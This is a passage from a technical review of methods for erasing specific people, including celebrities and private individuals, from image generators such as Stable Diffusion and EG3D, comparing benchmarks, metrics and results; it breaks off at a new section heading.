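A user who can't generate Newton by typing her name might try describing her. *EMMA* (Wei, Nakashima and Garcia, 2025) tests whether removal still works against such descriptions. The benchmark covers 206 things to remove, including objects, art styles, logos and 50 celebrities balanced by gender and ethnicity. It also measures how removal affects demographic bias and the way people who resemble the target are shown.

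One test used prompts containing each celebrity's name, prompts with a word attached to the name (such as "confidentTaylorSwift"), and short and long descriptions by ChatGPT that avoid the name. The GIPHY detector checked 30 generated pictures per prompt. The erasing score is the percentage of pictures in which the detector doesn't find the celebrity.

Unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 scored 96.0 on the short descriptions and 92.5 on the long ones because, as Wei and colleagues acknowledge, it can't turn most descriptions into the right person. By contrast, four native English speakers who checked a sample of the descriptions picked the right celebrity from five options 93% of the time.

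The effect of the edits is easier to see if the scores are reversed to show how often the celebrity still appears. CA, in the last row, is another removal method that works by further training.

| Model | Prompt gives the name | Short description | Long description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 89.7% | 4.0% | 7.5% |
| After MACE | 2.7% | 2.1% | 2.4% |
| After UCE | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
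| After CA | 29.0% | 9.3% | 10.8% |

Compared with the unedited model, MACE prevented 97% of appearances when the prompt gave the name, but only about half when the prompt was a short description. Its erasing scores don't reflect this difference, as they are close to 98 for all three kinds of prompt. When the prompt was a description, celebrities appeared more often after the CA edit than before it. Part of the reason may be that Wei and colleagues ran CA with more denoising steps than the unedited model, which could make any face easier to recognise.

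Retention scores also need a comparison with the unedited model. In the same benchmark, the detector recognised randomly chosen other celebrities in 78.7% of the unedited model's pictures and in 89.9% after MACE. Because the aim was to leave these people as they were, even an 11-point rise is an unwanted change. $Acc_s$ has the same limitation, because it measures whether people are recognisable and not whether the model draws them as it did before.

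In *Erasing with Precision*, Fuchi and Takagi (2025) use only prompts that make the unedited model draw the target without naming it. If the target no longer appears after the edit, the edit is then more likely to be the reason. Most of the 11 methods they tested were fairly effective against descriptions of celebrities, although some of the edited models still drew Donald Trump from certain prompts. They removed only four celebrities, and took the prompts for three of them from an existing collection.

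### Scores that measure the whole picture

Many papers also report two measures that are not specific to faces, the CLIP score and the Fréchet inception distance (FID). A CLIP score measures how well a picture fits its prompt. FID compares a large set of generated pictures with a set of real photographs, using features from a network trained to classify images. A lower FID means the sets are more alike.

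If the prompt is "Emma Watson on a red carpet" and the edited model draws another woman on a red carpet, most of the picture still matches the prompt, so the CLIP score may stay high even though Watson is gone. *Do Concept Replacement Techniques Really Erase Unacceptable Concepts?* (2025) notes that careful edits are especially likely to cause this because they change only the person's identity. The researchers used the GIPHY detector for celebrities instead.

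FID can be even more misleading. Wei and colleagues compared pictures from their celebrity prompts with photographs of everyday scenes. The FID was 130.03 for the unedited model and 84.20 after ESD edits, apparently a large improvement. One likely explanation is that the edited model drew fewer portraits, and pictures without a celebrity's face filling the frame look more like everyday scenes.

These scores are more useful for detecting a model that has broken down completely. When Fuchi and Takagi generated pictures from ordinary captions after removing a celebrity, one of the 11 methods kept only about a third of the original CLIP score. The other ten kept at least 97.5%, so the score barely distinguished them. It also couldn't measure damage to particular people, since ordinary captions don't name them.

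### Private people and newer models

A private person who asked for removal would differ greatly from the 200 celebrities in the test, who were chosen because Stable Diffusion 1.4 draws them well and the detector recognises them. GIPHY's engineers found that the pictures they had collected of less famous celebrities included more of the wrong people, and had to clean up the collection before training. *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026), which tests pictures of two celebrities together, describes earlier work that selected more strictly, keeping a prompt only if the detector recognised both people with at least 99% confidence.

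For most private people, typing their name never produced their face, so $Acc_e$ would be close to zero even before anyone edited the model. The risks for them are that the model has memorised a particular photograph, as happened with Ann Graham Lotz, or that a user uploads one. Testing for these risks means searching for copies, or verifying faces against photographs that the developer never had. The retained group also lacks private people, so a high $Acc_s$ doesn't show that the model still draws a target person's relatives properly from photographs of those relatives.

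Most of the published results also come from an old model. Wei and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 1.4 for four of their five methods and version 2.1 for the other, and Fuchi and Takagi used only 1.4. Farashah and colleagues tested removing nudity and art styles on the newer Stable Diffusion 3.5, but tested removing celebrities only on 1.4. Using the old model makes results easy to compare with earlier papers, and much of the existing code works only there because newer generators combine the prompt and the picture in different layers. But a newer model might draw Newton from a description that wouldn't produce him in version 1.4, and results from the old model can't show whether an edit would prevent that.

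The detectors used to judge these edits may also work less well on pictures from newer models. Farashah and colleagues found that a widely used nudity detector flagged 67.9% of the pictures that the newer generator FLUX.1 made from one set of hostile prompts. A second detector, designed to find unsafe content instead of exposed body parts, flagged only 11.5% of the same pictures. After the edit, some of the pictures that the nudity detector still flagged showed clothed people. The researchers suspect that FLUX's more realistic skin causes these errors. A celebrity detector from 2019 could make similar ones.

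Some researchers have tried other judges for newer generators. *GEM* (2026) removes celebrities from FLUX and then asks Google's Gemini whether each picture shows the named person. Any answer without the word "yes" counts as a no. The researchers call this conservative, but in a removal test it favours the edit, because the person counts as gone even if Gemini declines to identify anyone.

*Z-Erase* (2026) adds human judges because detectors can miss a person, report one who isn't there, or count a ruined picture as a clean removal. Participants compared pictures from several methods, whose names were hidden, and judged how completely the target had disappeared and how well unrelated content had survived. People notice ruined pictures easily, but they can recognise only faces they know. To test the removal of a private person this way, researchers would need to show the judges photographs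 of that person or recruit judges who know them.

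## How is a person removed when the request gives a name?

A name in a prompt, such as "Thandiwe Newton", passes through the text encoder and then through the cross-attention layers of the network that predicts the noise. A developer can intervene at either point, or retrain more of the network. The first methods, from 2023, used further training. Many later ones calculate new values for a few matrices in the cross-attention layers, and one of the newest changes only the text encoder. All the person-removal scores below come from Stable Diffusion 1.4. A low $Acc_e$ means the target people are gone, and a high $Acc_s$ means the retained people are still recognisable.

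### Training the model away from a name

At every denoising step, Stable Diffusion predicts the noise twice, once with the prompt and once with an empty prompt. The difference is what the prompt contributes, and the generator normally exaggerates it so that the picture fits the words better. ESD, which Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues introduced in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2023), trains the model to do the opposite when it reads the target person's name. The training target is

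$$\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)\;\leftarrow\;\epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t,t,\varnothing)-\eta\,\big[\epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t,t,c)-\epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t,t,\varnothing)\big]$$

The left side is the prediction of the model in training, with weights $\theta$, when it is given the encoded name $c$. The right side is computed with a frozen copy of the original model, with weights $\theta_0$. The symbol $\varnothing$ stands for the empty prompt, so the square brackets contain what the name adds to the prediction. The number $\eta$ sets the strength of the removal. At $\eta=0$ the name would stop affecting the prediction, and at $\eta=1$ it pushes the prediction as far away from Newton's face as it used to push it towards her face. The model itself generates the half-finished pictures $z_t$, so the developer needs her name but no photographs of her.

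In terms of probabilities, ESD aims for a model in which

$$P_\theta(x)\;\propto\;\frac{P_{\theta_0}(x)}{P_{\theta_0}(c\mid x)^{\eta}}$$

A picture $x$ becomes rarer the more strongly the original model associates it with Newton's name. Neither formula has a term for what should appear in her place, which helps explain why so many ESD pictures contain no face. The formulas also have no term for retained people. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models*, used ESD to remove ten celebrities. $Acc_e$ fell to 9.83%, but $Acc_s$ fell from 97.51% to 34.86%, so most of the retained people were lost too.

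Concept ablation, the method listed as CA in the EMMA results, gives the model somewhere to go. Kumari, Zhang and colleagues described it in *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2023). The developer chooses a broader term, such as "a woman" for Newton, and trains the model to make the same prediction for her name as for that term:

$$\min_\theta\;\big\|\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)-\bar\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c^*)\big\|^2$$

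Here $c^*$ is the encoded broader term, and the bar means that training treats the second prediction as a fixed target. After training, a user who types Newton's name should get a picture of some woman.

This goal is gentler than ESD's, and the model often doesn't reach it. *SPEED* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports an $Acc_e$ of 60.76% after concept ablation of ten celebrities, while Sun and colleagues measured 25.52%. Training for those ten people took 15 minutes in one test and 20 in the other. Newer methods do better than both ESD and concept ablation on the celebrity test, and some need only seconds.

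### Calculating the edit instead of training it

Each cross-attention layer has one matrix that turns an encoded token into a key and another that turns it into a value. Either can be called $W$. The key or value for a token $c$ is just the product $Wc$, so a developer can work out directly which new matrix $W'$ would give Newton's name a different key or value. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues did this in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (2024), usually called UCE. They look for the matrix that minimises

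$$\sum_{i\in E}\big\|W'c_i-Wc_i^*\big\|^2+\sum_{j\in R}\big\|W'c_j-Wc_j\big\|^2$$

The first sum runs over the names to change. For each one, it measures how far the new output is from the output that the original matrix gave for the replacement $c_i^*$, such as "a person". The second sum runs over the names to keep, and measures how far their outputs have moved from where they were. Setting the derivative to zero gives the solution in one line:

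$$W'=\Big(\sum_{i\in E}Wc_i^*c_i^\top+\sum_{j\in R}Wc_jc_j^\top\Big)\Big(\sum_{i\in E}c_ic_i^\top+\sum_{j\in R}c_jc_j^\top\Big)^{-1}$$

In practice, developers also add a small penalty for any change to $W$, which guarantees that the inverse exists. The calculation needs no pictures and takes about two seconds for a hundred people.

UCE's solution is the best compromise between the two sums, one for removal and one for protection. A compromise is needed because a change made for one encoded name also moves other names that overlap with it. The solution will therefore change Joe Biden slightly if the gain in removing Newton outweighs that change. These small changes accumulate as the list of removed people grows.

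### Directions that leave other names alone

SPEED forbids the compromise. Li and colleagues first collect the encoded names of the people to keep, and find the directions that are perpendicular to all of them. Any change confined to those directions has no effect on the listed names. If the columns of $\hat U$ are the free directions, the matrix $P=\hat U\hat U^\top$ strips everything else out of a proposed change $\Delta$, and

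$$(W+\Delta P)\,c_j=Wc_j\quad\text{for every retained name } j$$

The method then chooses the $\Delta$ that brings the target names closest to their replacements, with a penalty on the size of the change:

$$\min_\Delta\;\sum_{i\in E}\big\|(W+\Delta P)c_i-Wc_i^*\big\|^2+\|\Delta P\|^2$$

Stable Diffusion 1.4 encodes each token as 768 numbers, so there are only 768 independent directions, and each new retained name normally uses up one of them. A list of 768 sufficiently different names would leave no free directions for removing anybody. To avoid running out, Li and colleagues also treat a direction as free when the retained names have only small components along it, so those names are protected only approximately.

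They also shorten the list of retained names. They calculate an edit with no protection, measure how far it would move each name, and drop those that would move less than average. They then add slightly altered copies of the remaining names, so that the protection covers a small neighbourhood around each one. Finally, they require exact protection for the marker that opens each prompt and for the empty prompt, which both go into every picture. When they removed Van Gogh's style, these steps cut the average FID for four other painters from 50.43 to 29.35. FID here compares pictures from before and after the edit, so a lower number means less change.

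In practice, a method like UCE usually leaves some error for retained names, because their encodings overlap with those of the target names. Li and colleagues argue, with a proof, that this error can never be zero. That claim is too strong, because UCE's formula would leave the retained names unchanged if their encodings were perpendicular to those of all the target names.

SPEED's own guarantee is also limited, because it covers only one list of numbers for each retained name. In a real prompt such as "Joe Biden at a rally", several tokens pass through the layer, each influenced by others. After SPEED removed 100 people, $Acc_s$ fell from 89.66% to 85.54%, even though the method is designed to protect the retained names.

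### A separate adapter for each person

Lu and colleagues designed MACE to remove many people at once, and it combines calculation with training. It starts with the words around the name, which carry traces of it. MACE edits the key and value matrices so that "smiling" in "Thandiwe Newton smiling" gives the same output as in "a person smiling". The edit uses the same kind of least-squares formula as UCE, but at this stage it leaves the name's own tokens out of the first sum to avoid disturbing other people who share part of the name.

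Cleaning up the surrounding words isn't enough. With only this step and 100 people on the list, the detector still recognised them in 67.79% of their pictures.

The next step trains a small adapter for each person. The adapter is a LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which adds a correction $BD$ to a large matrix, where $B$ and $D$ are so thin that they contain few numbers. In MACE, $B$ is a single column and $D$ a single row. The original model draws eight pictures of the target person, and an image-segmentation program outlines the relevant region in each. Training then reduces the attention that patches inside the outline pay to the tokens of the name:

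$$\min\;\sum_{i\in S}\sum_{l}\big\|A^{i}_{t,l}\odot M\big\|^2$$

$A^{i}_{t,l}$ is the attention map for token $i$ in layer $l$ at noise level $t$, $S$ is the set of tokens in the name, and the mask $M$ keeps only the patches inside the outline. Each adapter trains for 50 steps.

To reduce the damage that removing Bill Clinton does to images of Bill Murray, Lu and colleagues concentrate training on noise levels between about 200 and 400 out of 1,000. At those levels, a portrait has already started to resemble a particular person.

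The last step merges the adapters into a single matrix. Simply averaging 100 adapters makes them interfere with each other, so MACE solves another least-squares problem:

$$\min_{W^*}\;\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\big\|W^*e_{ij}-(W'+\Delta W_i)\,e_{ij}\big\|^2+\lambda\sum_{p}\big\|W^*e_p-We_p\big\|^2$$

For each token $e_{ij}$ in the prompts about person $i$, the merged matrix $W^*$ should give the output that person's own adapter $\Delta W_i$ would give. For the protected words and names $e_p$, it should give the original output.

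Results for 100 people show how much each choice matters.

| Version of MACE, 100 people removed | $Acc_e$ | $Acc_s$ |
|---|---|---|
| Surrounding words only | 67.79% | 85.05% |
| With adapters, merged by averaging | 0.08% | 32.16% |
| With adapters, merged by least squares | 18.70% | 61.78% |
| The same, with training at chosen noise levels | 4.31% | 84.56% |

The averaged version removed the target people almost perfectly, but it also made two thirds of the retained people's pictures unrecognisable.

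Lu and colleagues chart their results for 1, 5 and 10 people without giving exact figures, and report that the combined score drops noticeably between 10 people and 100. When Li and colleagues ran MACE on ten people, they measured an $Acc_e$ of 1.62% and an $Acc_s$ of 87.73%, the latter about two points below the unedited model. In the same tests, MACE took about half an hour for 100 people, while SPEED, which relies on pure calculation, took five seconds.

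### Changing the text encoder

TEA, short for text encoder alignment, leaves the image network alone. Farashah and colleagues use a language model to write ten prompts about each target celebrity, and five matching "anchor" prompts for each, which keep the scene but leave out the celebrity. They then train two networks against each other. A small discriminator looks at the encoded tokens and tries to tell whether they came from a prompt about the celebrity or from an anchor. The text encoder learns to make the two kinds of prompt indistinguishable. Its training objective is

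$$\mathcal L=\lambda_{adv}\,\mathcal L_{adv}+\lambda_{pres}\,\mathcal L_{pres}$$

The removal loss $\mathcal L_{adv}$ is high when the discriminator can still identify the prompts about the celebrity. The preservation loss $\mathcal L_{pres}$ is high when the encodings of the anchor prompts have moved away from the originals, measured by the angle between each token's old and new encodings. For celebrities, the preservation loss has ten times the weight of the removal loss.

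The reasoning behind this is that the image network only sees encoded prompts. If it can't distinguish a prompt about Newton from a prompt about some other woman, it can't draw Newton more often for one than for the other. Farashah and colleagues express this as a bound, which can be written as

$$\mathcal R_c\;\le\;\mathcal R_a+g$$

$\mathcal R_c$ is the chance that a prompt about the target person produces their likeness, and $\mathcal R_a$ is the chance that an anchor prompt does. The gap $g$ measures how well the best possible classifier could tell the two kinds of prompt apart. Suppose anchors never produce Newton, and the best classifier flags 60% of the prompts about her and 55% of the anchors. She can then appear in at most 5% of the pictures made from prompts about her. The bound is a good reason for TEA's design, but it doesn't guarantee that the person is removed. TEA's discriminator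 is a two-layer network, so fooling it doesn't prove that every classifier would fail. The bound also applies only to the kind of prompts it averages over.

TEA aligns all the tokens in a prompt, for the same reason that MACE cleans up the surrounding words. In an experiment on removing nudity, an average of 11.76% of hostile prompts succeeded when only the tokens describing nudity were aligned, compared with 1.14% when every token was aligned.

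On the celebrity test, Farashah and colleagues removed 1, 5 and 10 people. $Acc_e$ stayed below 1% each time. $Acc_s$ was 89.8% for the unedited model, 89.7% after one removal and 82.6% after ten.

A loss of seven points for ten people is much larger than the losses other teams report for MACE or SPEED, possibly because TEA's preservation term covers the anchor prompts and doesn't use a list of celebrities to protect. Its figure may therefore be closer to the loss for a person no developer thought to list.

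TEA does better against deliberate attempts to recover removed people. Farashah and colleagues tested models with ten people removed using UnlearnDiff, an attack that uses full access to the model to search for prompts that recover the missing content. The attack succeeded in 92% of attempts against ESD, 76% against UCE and 4% against TEA. Each figure comes from only 50 pictures, but the differences are large. Even when $Acc_e$ is near zero on ordinary prompts, a determined user can still retrieve a removed person's face from some models.

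The experiment didn't test an easier attack. TEA doesn't alter the image network, and the original CLIP text encoder is public, so anyone running the edited Stable Diffusion on their own computer could swap the old encoder back in and generate images of Newton again. TEA therefore makes more sense for a company that keeps its model on its own servers.

### Rotating the weights

UCE, SPEED and MACE add to the original matrices, whereas Sun and colleagues multiply them by a rotation. The idea came from a small experiment with the word "cat". Halving the weights in the key and value matrices hardly affected the cats. Rotating a whole layer changed what the word produced, while rotating each column of the matrix separately ruined the pictures. They concluded that meaning depends more on direction than on size, and that image quality depends on preserving the angles between columns. One word is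 weak evidence for such general conclusions, although they fit earlier work on fine-tuning.

Their basic version keeps UCE's two sums but allows only an orthogonal matrix $Q$, one that preserves all lengths and angles:

$$\min_{Q^\top Q=I}\;\sum_{i\in E}\big\|QWc_i-Wc_i^*\big\|^2+\sum_{j\in R}\big\|QWc_j-Wc_j\big\|^2$$

This is a version of the orthogonal Procrustes problem, which has had a known solution since 1966. The method computes

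$$M=W\Big(\sum_{i\in E}c_i^*c_i^\top+\sum_{j\in R}c_jc_j^\top\Big)W^\top$$

factorises it as $M=U\Sigma V^\top$, where $U$ and $V$ are orthogonal and $\Sigma$ is diagonal, and sets $Q=UV^\top$.

A rotation preserves the distance between two points, so it can't merge them. If the output for the replacement, "celebrity", stays where it is, the output for "Thandiwe Newton" can't land exactly on it. UCE doesn't have this restriction. Sun and colleagues acknowledge a related limitation of their method, that pictures may end up somewhere between the target and the replacement.

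For long lists, they stop trying to match each name to its own replacement. They treat the outputs for all the target names as one subspace, and the outputs for the replacements as another, and penalise the part of the first that lies outside the second. The matrix to factorise becomes

$$M=-\lambda_e(I-R_*)R+W\big(\lambda_0K_0+\lambda_rC_0C_0^\top\big)W^\top$$

$R$ projects onto the target people's subspace and $R_*$ onto the replacements' subspace. $K_0$ summarises the words in a large collection of ordinary captions, and $C_0$ contains the encoded names of the people to be kept. With 100 people removed, using subspaces instead of individual names reduced $Acc_e$ from 7.59% to 3.44% and raised $Acc_s$ from 91.37% to 94.42%.

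The three weights control the trade-off between removing the target people and preserving everyone else. Raising the removal weight $\lambda_e$ from 900 to 1,200 reduced $Acc_e$ from 3.44% to 2.03%, but also lowered the score for retained people by almost five points. Someone has to choose the balance, because the formula doesn't determine it.

The teams also disagree about which matrices to edit. Li and colleagues change only the values, arguing that values control appearance and keys control layout. Sun and colleagues change only the keys. When Lu and colleagues trained each kind separately, changing the values alone for 50 steps reduced $Acc_s$ to 38.65%, compared with 80.54% for the keys alone. They got their best result by changing both. Since all three teams can remove people, a likeness evidently doesn't depend on only the keys or only the values.

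### What happens as the list grows

Li et al. and Sun et al. each tested several methods on the standard lists of celebrities. Each cell below gives $Acc_e$ and then $Acc_s$, in per cent.

| Method | Tested by | 10 removed | 50 removed | 100 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | Li and colleagues | 92.0 / 89.7 | 93.1 / 89.7 | 90.2 / 89.7 |
| Concept ablation | Li and colleagues | 60.8 / 77.9 | 64.0 / 75.4 | 42.9 / 58.8 |
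| UCE | Li and colleagues | 0.2 / 71.2 | 0.0 / 31.9 | 0.0 / 20.9 |
| MACE | Li and colleagues | 1.6 / 87.7 | 3.4 / 84.3 | 4.8 / 80.2 |
| SPEED | Li and colleagues | 1.8 / 89.1 | 3.5 / 88.5 | 5.9 / 85.5 |
| Unedited model | Sun and colleagues | 94.4 / 97.5 | 97.1 / 97.5 | 99.2 / 97.5 |
| ESD | Sun and colleagues | 9.8 / 34.9 | 26.2 / 34.5 | 18.8 / 24.2 |
| Concept ablation | Sun and colleagues | 25.5 / 87.3 | 1.9 / 32.3 | 0.8 / 11.1 |
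| UCE | Sun and colleagues | 2.5 / 90.9 | 38.9 / 88.3 | 58.7 / 76.8 |
| MACE | Sun and colleagues | 1.9 / 96.7 | 3.8 / 93.2 | 8.0 / 91.6 |
| SPEED | Sun and colleagues | 3.2 / 96.5 | 4.0 / 95.1 | 5.2 / 92.7 |
| Orthogonal erasure | Sun and colleagues | 0.6 / 96.9 | 2.7 / 95.9 | 3.4 / 94.4 |

Two teams got conflicting results when they used UCE to remove 100 people. One found that it removed every target person along with most of the people meant to be retained, while the other found that it left most of the target people in place. Both teams say they used the official code with default settings. Lu and colleagues also saw UCE damage the model once the list went beyond ten people, which supports the first result. In that test, the edited model no longer followed even ordinary captions, and its CLIP score fell from 26.5 to 13.5. A developer couldn't rely on UCE for 100 people under either set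 of results.

The unedited model's $Acc_s$ also differs by eight points between the two teams, so it is safer to compare methods within a single test. MACE, SPEED and orthogonal erasure all get worse slowly as more people are removed. At 100 removals, SPEED and orthogonal erasure lower $Acc_s$ for the retained people by three to five points, and orthogonal erasure scores 1.75 points higher than SPEED. That difference could be chance, because the test uses only 500 pictures of retained people, five for each person.

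Those scores may also be slightly too high. With 500 pictures, every score should be a multiple of 0.2 percentage points, but many, such as 85.54% and 94.42%, are not. The teams must have left some pictures out, probably those in which the detector found no face. If so, pictures in which a retained person's face vanished completely would not have lowered the score.

Longer lists of people to remove also need different settings. Sun and colleagues reduced the removal weight from 1,500 for ten people to 900 for 100, and Lu and colleagues gave the retained celebrities 25 times as much weight when removing 100 people as when removing one. These tests remove everybody in a single edit, but real requests would arrive one at a time. A developer using SPEED or orthogonal erasure could add a name by recalculating the edit from the original model, which takes seconds. But the settings might need adjusting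 again, and each new edit could change how the retained people look.

GLoCE, a 2025 method, avoids some of this competition by adding a separate module for each removed person. Each module has a gate that is meant to open only when the partly generated image matches its target. With ten people removed, Farashah and colleagues found that GLoCE kept $Acc_s$ close to the original, although its $Acc_e$ was 5.2%. GLoCE also made the model about 20% slower, and UnlearnDiff recovered the removed people in 38% of attempts.

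None of these tests covers more than 100 people. Lu and colleagues warn that the decline they saw between 10 and 100 could become a real obstacle with thousands, and a popular service could plausibly receive that many requests. At that scale, SPEED's list of people to protect would also reach the limit of 768 directions.

### Newer generators

Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1, both from 2024, use a transformer that processes the prompt's tokens and the picture's patches together. This complicates the calculated edits. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the encoded prompt enters every cross-attention layer unchanged, so a developer knows which numbers represent Newton's name at each one. In the newer design, each layer alters the prompt's tokens in response to the picture. The developer can know the numbers in advance only at the network's input, so Sun and colleagues edit embedding layers when they adapt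 their method to FLUX.1.

The evidence for removing people from these models is limited. Sun and colleagues show samples of an edit that removes Elon Musk from FLUX.1, but their measurements on that model cover only nudity and similar content. Li and colleagues show samples from Stable Diffusion 3 in their cartoon-character category but give no scores. GEM's results for celebrities on FLUX come from a different judge, so they aren't comparable with $Acc_e$ and $Acc_s$.

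TEA should be the easiest of these methods to transfer to newer generators, which still have text encoders. Farashah and colleagues edited all three text encoders in Stable Diffusion 3.5 to remove nudity, and the share of hostile prompts that succeeded fell from 42.79% to 7.49%. The share also fell in FLUX.1 when they put two of the edited encoders into it without further training. These experiments show that the approach can work on a transformer, but they don't test whether it can remove Newton from one without affecting her co-stars, because removing nudity doesn't involve telling one person's name from another's.

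## How is a face removed when no name is involved?

Suppose a cousin of Thandiwe Newton's, unknown to the public, also asks not to appear in generated pictures. Editing her name would not help, because typing it never produced her face, but a user could still generate pictures of her by uploading her photograph, even if the generator was not trained on any pictures of her. To protect her, a developer has to change what the generator does with every photograph of her, including ones the developer has never seen. That means altering a whole region of face space using only one or a few points inside it.

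Every method for removing a face without using a name needs at least one photograph of the person, so the cousin would have to send one to the company whose model she wants to be removed from.

### Swapping one face for another in a GAN

*Generative Unlearning for Any Identity* (Seo et al., 2024) defined the task that later teams adopted and proposed a method called GUIDE. The developer gets one photograph of the target person. After the edit, the generator should turn that photograph and others of the same person into somebody else, and rebuild other people as before.

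The generator in these experiments is EG3D, a GAN that builds a three-dimensional description of a head and renders it from any camera angle. An encoder turns the cousin's photograph into a latent code $w_u$. GUIDE draws a line from that code through the average face $\bar w$ and picks a replacement on the far side:

$$w_t=\bar w-d\,\frac{w_u-\bar w}{\|w_u-\bar w\|}$$

The distance $d$ sets how far beyond the average the replacement lies, and researchers disagree about whether it should be large or small. Seo and colleagues chose a point beyond the average because the average itself would give everyone the same replacement.

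Training then changes the generator until it produces from $w_u$ what the original produced from $w_t$. The loss sums the differences between the two results in three-dimensional features, general appearance, and identity as measured by ArcFace. This would change the output for only one code, so GUIDE also applies the same small shift to both codes and trains on the shifted pair, to try to cover photographs it never received. To protect other people, it generates random faces and penalises any change in how they look, so it needs no photographs of the real people whose faces should be kept.

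Most teams measure success with CurricularFace, a face recogniser whose scores run from about 0 for unrelated faces to 1 for identical ones. Cancino Estrada and colleagues looked up each photograph's closest match in CelebA-HQ, a collection of 30,000 celebrity portraits. Scores clustered around 0.8 for the same person and around 0.25 for lookalikes, with a gap near 0.4. The study used ArcFace, a different recogniser, so its figures are only a rough guide to CurricularFace scores.

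By that standard, GUIDE can remove one person. Chen and colleagues tested it on CelebA-HQ faces, which were not in EG3D's training data. The edited generator's version of the supplied photograph had a similarity score of 0.02 with the original generator's version. Other photographs of the same person scored 0.23, about what a lookalike would score.

### A continuous path

GUIDE retrains all 28.2 million weights of the generator's main network. LEGATO, the method that Chen and colleagues propose, leaves those weights alone and inserts small adapters between the network's stages. Each adapter moves the half-built face $h$ along a path given by a differential equation, $dh/dt=f(h,t,\theta)$, which the program follows in four steps:

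$$h(t+1)=h(t)+\Delta t\, f(h(t),t,\theta)$$

Training adjusts only $f$, which has 1.51 million weights across all the adapters. An additional loss keeps the path smooth by penalising sudden changes in $f$ from one step to the next:

$$\mathcal L_{TC}=\sum_t\big\|f(h(t+1),t+1,\theta)-f(h(t),t,\theta)\big\|^2$$

On the same CelebA-HQ test, LEGATO lowered the score for other photographs of the target person to 0.18, compared with 0.23 for GUIDE. It also changed the generator's output less: the FID between faces from the original and edited generators was 6.09, compared with 7.44 for GUIDE.

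Much of this improvement comes from using an adapter at all. Chen and colleagues also tried an ordinary LoRA-style adapter with the same number of weights but no continuous path. It scored 0.16 on other photographs, slightly better than LEGATO, and had an FID of 7.08. The path therefore seems to improve FID by about one point.

Chen and colleagues' results hardly support their description of the step size $\Delta t$ as a control for how strongly the model forgets. The step size mostly affects how much damage the edit does. Between step sizes of 0.1 and 0.6, the score for other photographs stayed at 0.18, while the FID moved between 6.09 and 6.85. A step size of 1.0 lowered the score to 0.15 and raised the FID to 7.59.

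LEGATO has a clearer advantage over GUIDE when removal requests arrive one after another. With GUIDE, other photographs of the target people scored 0.42 after the second removal and 0.47 after the third, so the generator was again drawing faces close to theirs. LEGATO's scores were 0.19 and 0.20.

Chen and colleagues offer a proof that removals by their method can't conflict, based on the fact that two solutions of such an equation never cross. But the proof assumes that each person occupies a separate region with space around it, and that training changes $f$ only inside the regions of the people to be removed. The training loss doesn't enforce this, and assuming it comes close to assuming the conclusion. Also, if paths literally never cross, the cousin's face can't end up exactly where her replacement's does. The three removals in a row are better evidence than the proof that removals don't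 conflict.

### A learned substitute for each person

The FID figures for GUIDE and LEGATO describe random faces, not particular retained people. Nguyen and colleagues checked how recognisable those people remained. After GUIDE removed one person from CelebA-HQ, retained people from the same collection scored only 0.51 for similarity to their earlier versions, where an unchanged face would score 1. Randomly generated faces fared better in the team's pictures, which may be why the FID showed little damage.

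SUGAR, their alternative, trains a small network $T$ to choose the replacement instead of using a fixed rule:

$$w_t=\bar w-d\,\frac{T(w_u-\bar w)}{\|T(w_u-\bar w)\|}$$

The network learns to keep the three-dimensional features close to the target person's while making the final image look like someone else. When the researchers dropped the requirement to keep the features close, the replacements collapsed into unrealistic patterns. One network produces the replacements for everyone on the list.

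GUIDE's target for a removed person lies beyond the average face, although Nguyen and colleagues describe it as the average face itself. In their tests, GUIDE's outputs still gathered in a recognisable cluster, so someone who uploaded the cousin's photograph could tell that she had asked for removal. SUGAR's substitutes mix with ordinary faces, which makes removal harder to detect.

SUGAR also protects the surroundings of each removed person. It samples latent codes on a small shell around the person's code, and estimates how much each weight $\theta_i$ of the generator matters for drawing the faces there. This gives an importance $F_i$, and training then penalises changes to the important weights:

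$$\mathcal L_{ewc}=\frac12\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_i^*)^2$$

Here $\theta_i^*$ is the weight before the edit. In the settings Nguyen and colleagues list, SUGAR aims to change faces within a distance of 15 of the removed person's code, and the protected shell lies at 30. In effect, the developer sets the boundary of who counts as that person somewhere between those two distances, and sets it at the same distance for everyone.

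The table gives the similarity between faces before and after the edit. Removed people should score low and retained people high.

| People removed | GUIDE, removed | GUIDE, retained | SUGAR, removed | SUGAR, retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.57 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.50 |
| 50 | −0.04 | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| 100 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| 200 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.41 |

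The rows up to 50 use faces from FFHQ, the collection of 70,000 photographs used to train EG3D. Retention improves between 50 and 100, so the last two rows probably use different faces. It is therefore safer to compare the methods within a row than across rows.

After 50 removals, GUIDE had changed the retained people almost as completely as the removed ones. SUGAR did much better, but its scores for the two groups were only 0.12 apart, and the retained people scored 0.36, when they should have been above the gap near 0.4. At 100 and 200 removals, Nguyen and colleagues noticed softened or shifted features in some retained faces.

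SUGAR did better with human judges than on these scores. Participants saw a photograph and five generated faces, one made from that photograph by the edited generator and four from similar-looking people. They could also answer that none matched. They picked the right face for 86% of retained people after SUGAR, and for 1.9% after GUIDE. For removed people, between 80% and 100% of participants failed to find a match with either method. Each question got only six or seven answers, but the difference for retained people is far too large to be due to chance.

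SUGAR also worked when removal requests arrived in four rounds of two people each. The similarity score for retained people rose from 0.57 after the first round to 0.62 after the last, while with GUIDE it fell from 0.33 to 0.22. But SUGAR's FID for those retained faces rose from 68 to 100 over the same rounds, so the images were getting worse in some way other than identity.

Removing a person is of little use if they reappear when wearing glasses. Nguyen and colleagues removed five people, then added glasses or tattoos to their photographs. The scores changed only from 0.30 to 0.28 with glasses and to 0.34 with tattoos.

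### Redirecting a face embedding

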